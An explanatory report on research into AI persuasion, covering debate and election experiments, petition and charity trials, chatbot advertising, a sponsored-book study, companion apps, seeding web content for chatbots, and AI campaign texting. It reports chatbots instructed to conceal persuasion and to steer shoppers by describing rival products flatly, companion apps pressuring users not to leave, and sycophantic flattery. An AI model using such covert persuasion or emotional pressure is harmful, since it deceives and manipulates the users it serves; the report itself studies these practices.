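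The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a gap of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI kept people talking for as many exchanges as the fast one, so lost interest does not explain why its lead disappeared. Compared with the fast AI, participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker, felt they had learned about 12 points less, and found it more human. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

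The researchers attribute the fast AI's advantage to claim density. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the fast AI had no significant advantage over people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

Claim density probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made about three before it and fewer than five afterwards. Yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made 12. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their model, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, though the interval only just reached zero. Human persuaders seem to persuade more with each claim, but they can't type as many claims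 as an AI.

### Persuasive arguments and true ones

The participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their suspicions of lying did not help, and they were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so whoever chooses and instructs the model largely determines its accuracy.

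Arguing for something true may help human persuaders more than it helps AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders won agreement 83% of the time and human persuaders 65%. The humans succeeded significantly more often when they argued for the truth. The AI's advantage from arguing for the truth was smaller and fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The samples were small, so this is weak evidence that the advantage really differs between humans and AI.

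People who find an argument persuasive are not necessarily judging its logic. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 written debates on British politics between 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups. More than 3,000 readers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, and their choices ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student. A second ranking used a formal system of debating rules, which determines a winner from what each side has claimed and conceded. In that ranking the AI set-ups dropped substantially and the students were competitive. The students were not experts, a language model classified the debaters' moves, and readers often disagreed with one another. Readers could also find a speaker more persuasive without changing their own opinion, so the result shows only that AI text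 sounds persuasive to onlookers even when its arguments are weaker by one strict standard.

### Voters in three elections

Persuading people about policy proposals is easier than persuading them about candidates in a national election, since many people have never thought much about the proposals. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate in the weeks or months before a real vote. Waldron (2026) gives the main results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

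Two months before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and wrote down their reasons. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, the researchers gave these reasons to a chatbot, and each participant then talked with it for about six minutes. The researchers chose at random which candidate the chatbot would support. Participants knew that it was an AI and, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that it would try to persuade them.

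The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points before the 2025 elections. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points. A plausible explanation is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before, whereas few Massachusetts voters had a settled view on psychedelics. The experiments did not test that explanation, and it fits the results from Canada and Poland less well.

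People can change how they rate a candidate without changing how they vote. Rand told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions are not votes. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist not involved in the work, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate without changing your view of your own.

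Like the expert trials, the voter experiments suggest that facts help chatbots persuade. Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality, and much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban might also hurt a model's performance in other ways, so the result may overstate how much facts contribute. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. An AI did the fact-checking, but a politically balanced panel of ordinary people found the same pattern, so the AI's leanings alone don't explain it.

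### Chatbots and campaign adverts

The 3.9-point shift among Trump voters was about four times the effect of traditional adverts in experiments from the 2016 and 2020 elections, though those experiments had different participants and conditions. For a more direct comparison, Chen and colleagues included an advert in the first of their two experiments with seven models. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so someone who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted in full, while someone who moved from strong to mild opposition didn't count at all. Their figures are therefore not comparable with points on a 0 to 100 scale.

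One experiment tested support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A 30- to 60-second campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with a video that had nothing to do with politics. Conversations with four models from mid-2025 raised it by 20.3 points on average, and even the least persuasive model, Grok 4, had a larger effect than the campaign video. A second comparison was planned on the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the human video blank. The researchers used the video's effect from one of their earlier experiments and reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The models' effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure.

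A year earlier the same group had found no significant difference between a chatbot and such videos. Newer models have probably improved, but the two formats also require different amounts of attention. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, several times what a person speaking at an ordinary pace can say in a minute. A campaign can learn from the result which of the two products persuades people more once they are paying attention, but it remains unclear whether AI argues better than the people in the video.

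In the second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The margins of error overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain. Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the more liberal position, as the pro-Harris chatbot had been. Chen and colleagues can't say whether this difference comes from the models, the conservative participants, Prolific's membership or the two issues.

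### From opinions to actions

Campaigns and charities mostly want people to do something, such as vote, sign a petition or give money. Researchers had assumed that whatever changes opinions most would also work best on behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model, instructed not to reveal that its purpose was persuasion, tried to get each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Participants counted as signatories only if they entered their real name and email address on the petition website.

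A conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These effects are comparable to or larger than those of face-to-face canvassing in earlier studies.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. A prompt that let the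 model choose among all the strategies increased signatures most, by 23.7 points, and asking people to plan when and how they would sign added 21.2.

With 15 and eight data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The results for the information prompt are stronger evidence because they came out the same way in both experiments. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Getting sympathisers to act has long been a campaign goal in itself, and a trial that measures only opinions misses it.

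In the last of the expert trials, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI, which had beaten debaters at changing opinions, could also beat fundraisers at raising money. The fundraisers were canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Participants had only just received the £1, so this result is weak evidence about standing orders or large gifts.

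### How long the effects last

In the levers study, a bit more than a third of the effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports about the same for the American voters. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the expert trials in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again.

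| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI (points) | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders (points) | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's lead (points) | 5.6 | 1.5 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had faded. The rest was still distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect was not. In the donation trial, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and not everyone returned for it, although people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

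Even a small effect after ten months answers the common objection that participants in these trials merely tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Few people would keep that up for so long, and by then they had probably forgotten which position the chatbot had argued for. Careless answering can't explain the effect either. The AI's effect also faded less than the human one, with about 14% remaining compared with 5%. It might have faded faster, because long, rapid messages leave little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly.

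Because the effect decays, a campaign's single AI conversation with someone in the spring would have little effect left by the autumn. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up or merely renew the same temporary shift.

### Why the 2025 meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools the results of seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and people. The average difference in persuasiveness was g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If opinions on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points from person to person, 0.02 is half a point. On this evidence, AI and people were about equally persuasive.

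The search for studies ended in May 2025, five months before the expert trials began. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven tested a single written message, which was under 200 words in five of them. Short texts remove AI's advantage in conversation, as did holding the AI to a debater's length and pace in the expert trials. The two findings of roughly zero are therefore compatible, and the newer trials' other results differ mainly because the AI could write without a length limit.

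The meta-analysis offers weak evidence for this. Results varied far more between studies than chance would produce, and in an analysis that considered the AI model, the format and the subject together, conversations favoured AI over people by 0.49 more than single messages did. But that analysis fitted five effects to 12 data points. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe and suggests that it fits noise as well as signal.

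An older and larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments and 53,977 people, also found no overall difference between AI and people in persuasiveness. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI matched people at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour but was worse at changing intentions. The AI in those experiments included tools such as automated newscasts, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

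### What the trials leave out

These trials pay participants for their attention, which a campaign would have to attract. The follow-up cannot resolve this objection, because everyone who returned had already had the conversation. The objection is about how many people a persuader reaches, which is separate from how much it persuades those who listen.

Volunteers may also differ from the general public. Many of those in the expert trials took part several times and could have learned to play along, but the AI's lead was just as clear in their first session. It also held in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by age, politics and other characteristics, which makes it less likely that the lead depends on some peculiarity of the sample. However, every subgroup excludes people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger for £12 an hour.

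Each participant in these trials also hears from only one persuader, with nobody arguing the other side. Vargiu and Nai note that real campaigns surround voters with competing messages. Two equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides might largely cancel each other out, but none of these experiments tested that.

All the persuaders were strangers, but much persuasion happens between friends, colleagues, or doctors and patients. An AI that is more persuasive than an unknown debater may not be more persuasive than someone the person knows. People can also come to trust an assistant they use every day. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI persuaders won agreement 90% of the time if they had been consistently helpful earlier and 55% if their record was mixed. Human persuaders gained no significant advantage from a good record. Tests that use a single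 chat with an unfamiliar chatbot may therefore underestimate how persuasive a familiar one could be.

The restriction to text probably favours the AI most. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, well below the speed of ordinary speech, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Canvassers who work by text message can paste in prepared answers. People would argue several times faster in speech, and an AI would have to slow down to a pace listeners can follow. Both changes would bring the debate close to the condition in which the AI's lead disappeared.

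Trials with speech have so far shown only that AI can persuade by voice, and the two described here did not compare it with a human speaker. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who exchanged audio clips with an AI changed their views significantly more than people in control conversations, but they could also read a transcript. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people spoke with GPT-4o about a contested political topic. The model flattered and agreed with people almost constantly, which affected how they experienced the conversation but not how much their opinions changed.

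Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places the human peak higher still, citing top comedians, a diplomat such as Henry Kissinger, or Bill Clinton talking politics in person. These people build relationships, choose their moment and hold an audience's attention, and a 14-minute text chat with a stranger on an assigned subject gives them little chance to do any of this.

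## Commercial persuasion and the shaping of chatbot answers

A shop can tell whether its persuasion worked more easily than a political campaign can, because it can count sales. Companies can therefore test and adjust their sales chatbots. A company may persuade customers through a system it runs, such as a shopping assistant, an advert inside a chatbot or a companion app. It may also try to influence what someone else's chatbot tells people by publishing material where that chatbot is likely to find it.

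### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a shop tells its chatbot to favour some products. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page. The others each talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

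| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

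The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

Salvi and colleagues stress that the rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate with the search page. Because the search page did no better than chance, the comparison between the second and third rows is more useful. Those two groups used the same interface and differed only in the instruction to persuade, which added 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly.

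The effect of labels is uncertain. Labels and a warning lowered the rate at which readers chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points. This was not statistically significant, but the margin of error also allows for a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled group took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, so readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. More than half of the readers chose a sponsored book despite the labels, but this does not establish that labels have no effect.

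The chatbots persuaded largely by describing the books unequally. They wrote about 67 words more on a sponsored book than on the others and praised it in emotional terms. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. Some of that association may reflect which readers were easy to persuade, because Salvi and colleagues let the models choose their tactics. Unlike the political chatbots that did best by giving many facts, these chatbots used less analytical language for the books they were promoting. They rarely made things up, and a check for false statements would miss the flat descriptions.

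After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar, so many of them probably cared little which book they picked and were easier to steer as a result. Once the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

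The experiment covered one cheap product in one session, and participants did not spend their own money. It could also understate what advertisers can do, since a real advertiser would match its products to the shopper instead of picking them at random.

### Which assistants carry adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. By late August the adverts were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October OpenAI extended them to 89 countries in total, and by then more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to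 26 more countries*.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see adverts. OpenAI labels each advert, separates it visually from the answer, and promises that advertisers neither influence answers nor see conversations. It chooses adverts based on the conversation's topic, past chats and the user's reactions to earlier adverts, though users can turn personalisation off. During the test, it barred adverts near the topics of health, mental health and politics. OpenAI reports no effect on consumer trust, based on its own measures.

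Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of two formats that place adverts closer to the answer in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In one, Google's Gemini model writes an advert to fit the user's question. In the other, an advert appears as an entry in a list of recommendations, for example when someone asks for the best language apps before a trip. Only the "Sponsored" label distinguishes it from the other entries, according to PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers*. In both formats, Gemini also explains the product in text that Google calls independent.

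The separate Gemini app had no adverts in April 2026. Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reported that Google had "no plans" for them in January, but that its chief business officer was open to the idea three months later. On 5 December, Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind job advert had revealed a plan for adverts based on users' conversations. Microsoft has tested adverts inside conversations with its Copilot assistant since late 2025, according to the trade newsletter The Keyword.

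The book experiment suggests that a rule about who writes the answer protects users more than a label does. In the experiment, the largest gains came with lukewarm descriptions of competing products. A company that controls the whole answer can produce such descriptions, but an advertiser with a separate box under ChatGPT's answer cannot. Google's new shopping adverts fall in between. Gemini writes a custom explanation of why the advertiser's product may suit the customer, but the advertiser does not control what Gemini writes about rival products.

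Sales agents come closest to the persuasive chatbot in the experiment. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes a format in which clicking an advert opens a conversation with the business's own agent, which can answer questions, recommend products and collect the customer's details. OpenAI started testing these agents with selected American advertisers in September. Google has announced a similar agent for search adverts. In its example, a student asks a university's agent questions instead of filling in a form. A rule that adverts must not influence answers offers no protection here, because the agent's answers are themselves advertising.

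OpenAI's evidence that its adverts work includes an online shop that earned three times what it spent over 28 days. That figure includes sales to customers who would have bought from the shop anyway. Still, in most campaigns advertisers now pay per click or have the system aim for an outcome such as a sale, so they and OpenAI can quickly see which adverts get a response.

### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

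OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent using it, according to the marketing news site CMOtech. Many makers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a direct interest in longer sessions because they earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes adverts. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye.

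The researchers first audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for emotional pressure to stay. They found it in 374 of 1,000 replies from five of the apps. The rate was highest at PolyBuzz (59%) and lowest at Chai (13.5%), with Replika and Character.ai in between. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness aid. The most common tactic, complaining that the user was leaving too soon, was also one of the mildest. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models picked them up from fiction and other people's conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation can apply in either case.

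De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics keep people talking. They paid 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six scripted replies. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

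| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
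| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral farewell did. Participants stayed out of curiosity, or wrote back in irritation when the companion was pushy. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Hinting that the companion had one more thing to tell them worked best and posed the least risk to the company, since it did not make people more inclined to quit, complain to others or hold the company liable. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but a company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

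These effects are brief, with the most effective tactic keeping people chatting for about 80 seconds longer. When the researchers read 250 of the prolonged conversations, they found that three-quarters of the participants had said again that they were leaving, and many had replied only to be polite. In another experiment, the effect was the same after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic doesn't seem to need an established relationship. It would take a longer study to show whether it increases use over weeks, or works on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. The tactic can also work only when people say goodbye. Across three other collections of chats, they did so in 12% to 23% of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones.

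### How outsiders reach a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's promise that advertisers do not influence answers covers the adverts that OpenAI sells. Outsiders can still influence answers through the web pages in a model's training data. Many chatbots also search the web when asked a question and write answers from the pages they find. Material on those pages can appear in answers as soon as a search finds it, while material that enters only the training data cannot appear until the next model.

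Marketers call the attempt to get into these answers "answer engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation", after search engine optimisation, the older business of moving a website up the list of search results. A website's owner is usually easy to identify in a list of results, but the source of a chatbot's answer is harder to see. The chatbot rewords the material and mixes it with other sources, so the reader may never visit the original page. If the answer includes a link, it may lead to a forum where an apparently ordinary user recommends a product. The page doesn't show that a company paid for the recommendation, so the chatbot's developer has nothing to label.

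The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum for people who experiment on their own bodies, believe that sellers are planting brand names in its threads for chatbots to pick up. Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the moderators now restrict discussion of peptides and hormone replacement therapy to weekly threads. Peptides are a broad class of injectable compounds, some approved as medicines and others thinly regulated products that people take to build muscle or slow ageing. According to the moderators, sellers start with a broad question that draws many replies, such as whether the enthusiasm for vitamin D is justified, because chatbots are more likely to pick up busy threads. Brand names then appear in the comments as if by chance. Some of the accounts have long, ordinary-looking histories, and some belong to real people whom the sellers pay.

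The moderators say they recognise these posts mostly by pattern, and they worry about punishing innocent members. Their account is good evidence that they consider the problem serious enough to restrict two of the forum's popular subjects, but weaker evidence of how many posts came from sellers. They did not measure how often a chatbot repeated one. A seller's post also competes with a large amount of other online material about peptides.

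### Correcting a chatbot and campaigning through it

Some people have an honest reason to publish information for chatbots to use. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for the board of the Denver area's public transport authority. When voters asked chatbots about the race, the chatbots seemed to have no information about it. The candidate arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a reference site about American elections, so that the site would list the race. The profiles gave voters accurate, publicly available information they had lacked, and benefited his opponents as much as him.

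This kind of correction probably works more often than covert promotion of a well-known product, because a single reliable page may supply the whole answer when the web contains almost nothing else on a subject. But the story comes from Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a left-leaning organisation that supports new candidates, and it includes no comparison of the answers before and after the correction. Haines says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them, but his team also built the tool that candidates use to track those answers.

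Other campaign work is partly open and partly concealed. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch that the consultancy Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed writing hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily use, paying for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and producing content for YouTube and Reddit. Its staff would then track the chatbots' answers to political questions and keep revising the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

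A page on the candidate's own website has a clear source. Readers of a paid article elsewhere may not know who paid for it, and a Reddit post that hides its connection to the campaign is concealed promotion even if every word is true. Voters may not know the source of even the openly published material if a chatbot repeats the campaign's description of a policy without saying it came from the campaign. Visigent's chief executive, Thomas Howell, argues that if campaigns don't supply the right information, nobody knows what the chatbots will pick up instead. The Denver case supports his point about missing facts, but that point hardly justifies paying to become the recommended candidate.

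The pitch shows what a consultancy was selling, but not whether Minogue's campaign bought the plan. The campaign did not answer Reuters' questions. There does seem to be demand for such services, at fees from a few hundred dollars a month to tens of thousands, and Visigent counts six political campaigns among its clients. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic organisation, told Reuters that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote.

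Tracking a chatbot's answers would not by itself show that a placement worked, because chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next and developers update them. A consultancy would have to ask each question many times before and after publishing, and compare the change in answers with the change on subjects it had left alone. It would then know whether it had influenced the chatbot, but not whether it had persuaded any voters. The book experiment doesn't settle that either, since the models there had instructions to persuade, whereas a chatbot that repeats a planted claim is only answering a question.

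State propagandists use the same method on a larger scale. Some propaganda sites publish articles in bulk for machines to read, so they don't need human readers. A state can benefit from a chatbot's answer even if it doesn't recommend anything, as long as it includes a false story as one of several accounts of an event, especially an obscure event that reputable newspapers have not covered. The number of articles on these sites measures the effort behind them. To measure their influence, researchers have to ask chatbots about the sites' subjects, count the answers that contain the sites' claims, and separate those that present a claim as fact from those that correct it.

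## Election campaigns that use AI to talk to voters

Some campaigns now text voters and use a language model to answer anyone who writes back. This lets them start the conversation, whereas a campaign that publishes material for other companies' chatbots has to wait for voters to ask about the race. Four days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI-answered texts.

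### A texting programme from start to finish

One of the best-documented programmes ran before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group that raises and spends money on judicial elections, supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It hired Convos, a start-up that sells AI text conversations to campaigns, after Joe Bachman, a co-founder of the group, saw that most residents were undecided with less than two months to go, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

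The client supplies the material, and Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* lists candidates' biographies, platforms, policies and events. For Taylor, Convos also added her voting history as a state legislator and the practical details of the election that voters asked about. Tom Carroll, the company's co-founder, says the assistant relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts, unlike ChatGPT. This can only describe the facts the assistant is supposed to use, because a model trained only on campaign documents could not hold a conversation. According to CBS News, these agents run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, with approved material and instructions added. The model can still produce claims that are not in that material.

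The vendor then instructs the model. Convos has its agents write one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Some campaigns' agents copy deep canvassing, the listening method that did poorly in the levers study. But voters who talk at length also tell the campaign a lot, so a campaign might choose the method even if it persuades fewer people.

In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies, as the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. In Wisconsin the text introduced its sender as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Defend Our Courts says it texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and more than 10,000 responded. Convos promises answers within 30 seconds in any language,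 and voters can write to the same number again later in the campaign.

Campaigns collect information from these conversations. Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that Convos gives clients detailed reports on the questions, concerns and frustrations that come up most. Campaigns can also receive the transcripts. The texting company Subtext, which sells a similar product with the AI firm aKillion, says the system adds every exchange to the voter's file, then uses the conversations to sort voters into audiences.

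Campaigns saw the value of these records before texting agents became common. Jackson and Martin (2024), in *Forget Deepfakes*, interviewed Shamaine Daniels, a candidate who used an AI caller named Ashley to talk to voters. Daniels said that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023, while Ashley cost much less and could ask open-ended questions. She thought her platform might have been much different if she'd had such a tool in earlier races. But pollsters try to reach a representative sample, and fewer than one in a hundred of the Wisconsin voters who got a text wrote back. People who answer a campaign's text are probably more interested in politics than those who delete it, so the transcripts can show what some voters ask about but are a poor guide to how many others care.

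### How many voters reply

The Wisconsin figures give a response rate of about 0.9%, similar to that of Chen and colleagues' online advert. This rate may overstate how many people talked to the assistant. Deseret News reports more than 10,000 conversations, but Wisconsin Public Radio reports more than 10,000 people who responded, and a response could be a single message asking the sender to stop.

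Vector Political, another vendor, reports higher rates that are hard to reconcile with its totals. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told NPR in July that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Those percentages imply that 0.5% to 2% of the people Vector texts exchange ten or more. By July, Vector had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If each text had gone to a different person, a 5% response rate would have meant 125,000 replies. Vector may have texted the same people several times, or it may count only longer exchanges as conversations.

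By late October, Vector had sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News, or a little over one conversation per hundred texts. Subtext advertises a "peak" response rate of 4.77%, which it calls nearly five times the industry standard. That peak is the best result the company chose to report, but the comparison implies an industry standard of about 1%, which matches the rate in Wisconsin.

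All these figures come from companies that sell the service or from their clients, and nobody independent seems to have checked them. Vendors have little reason to understate response rates, so the low figures are more believable than the high ones. None of the figures measures whether the texts changed any votes, and Taylor's large margin doesn't show that they did, since she might have won comfortably without them.

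### Errors, privacy and voters who don't know

A model that answers thousands of people can repeat a mistake before anyone on the campaign notices. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win provides organising and fundraising tools to progressives, told NPR that the risks of AI texting outweigh the benefits. A chatbot may give false information, and a hostile voter can lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Rifkin has an interest in this view because his company competes for clients with those that sell AI texting, but consultants who use AI for other work have had similar trouble. In a survey of members of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, 66% reported problems with the accuracy or reliability of AI's output.

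There seems to be no public audit of how often campaign texting agents give wrong answers. The closest evidence is about general chatbots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found that leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*. An agent with a short list of approved facts may be more accurate, but perhaps only on questions the list covers, such as the date of the election.

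It can also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. The Wisconsin assistant discussed Taylor's record, but Taylor's campaign did not run the assistant. A spokesperson said that the campaign couldn't control what outside groups did and that voters should examine the candidates independently.

Privacy problems arise because the conversation feels private. A voter might tell a seemingly helpful assistant about a worry over hospital bills, and a campaign that buys a product like Subtext's then has that worry on file under the voter's name. Convos says it honours requests to stop texting, but these don't erase what the voter has already said. Campaign staff can also expose data by putting it into the wrong tool. The newsletter Anchor Change warns that consumer versions of AI tools often train on what people type into them, while the versions sold to organisations do not. In its May 2026 survey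 of 68 campaign professionals, 33% said they had no AI policy.

The disclosure in the Wisconsin text was voluntary. Convos encourages its clients to say in the first text that an AI is writing, but doesn't require it. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this, but most states do not. Andrew Missey, Convos's other co-founder, says some people reply more readily and at greater length when they know they are talking to an AI, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. If he is right, campaigns lose little by disclosing it.

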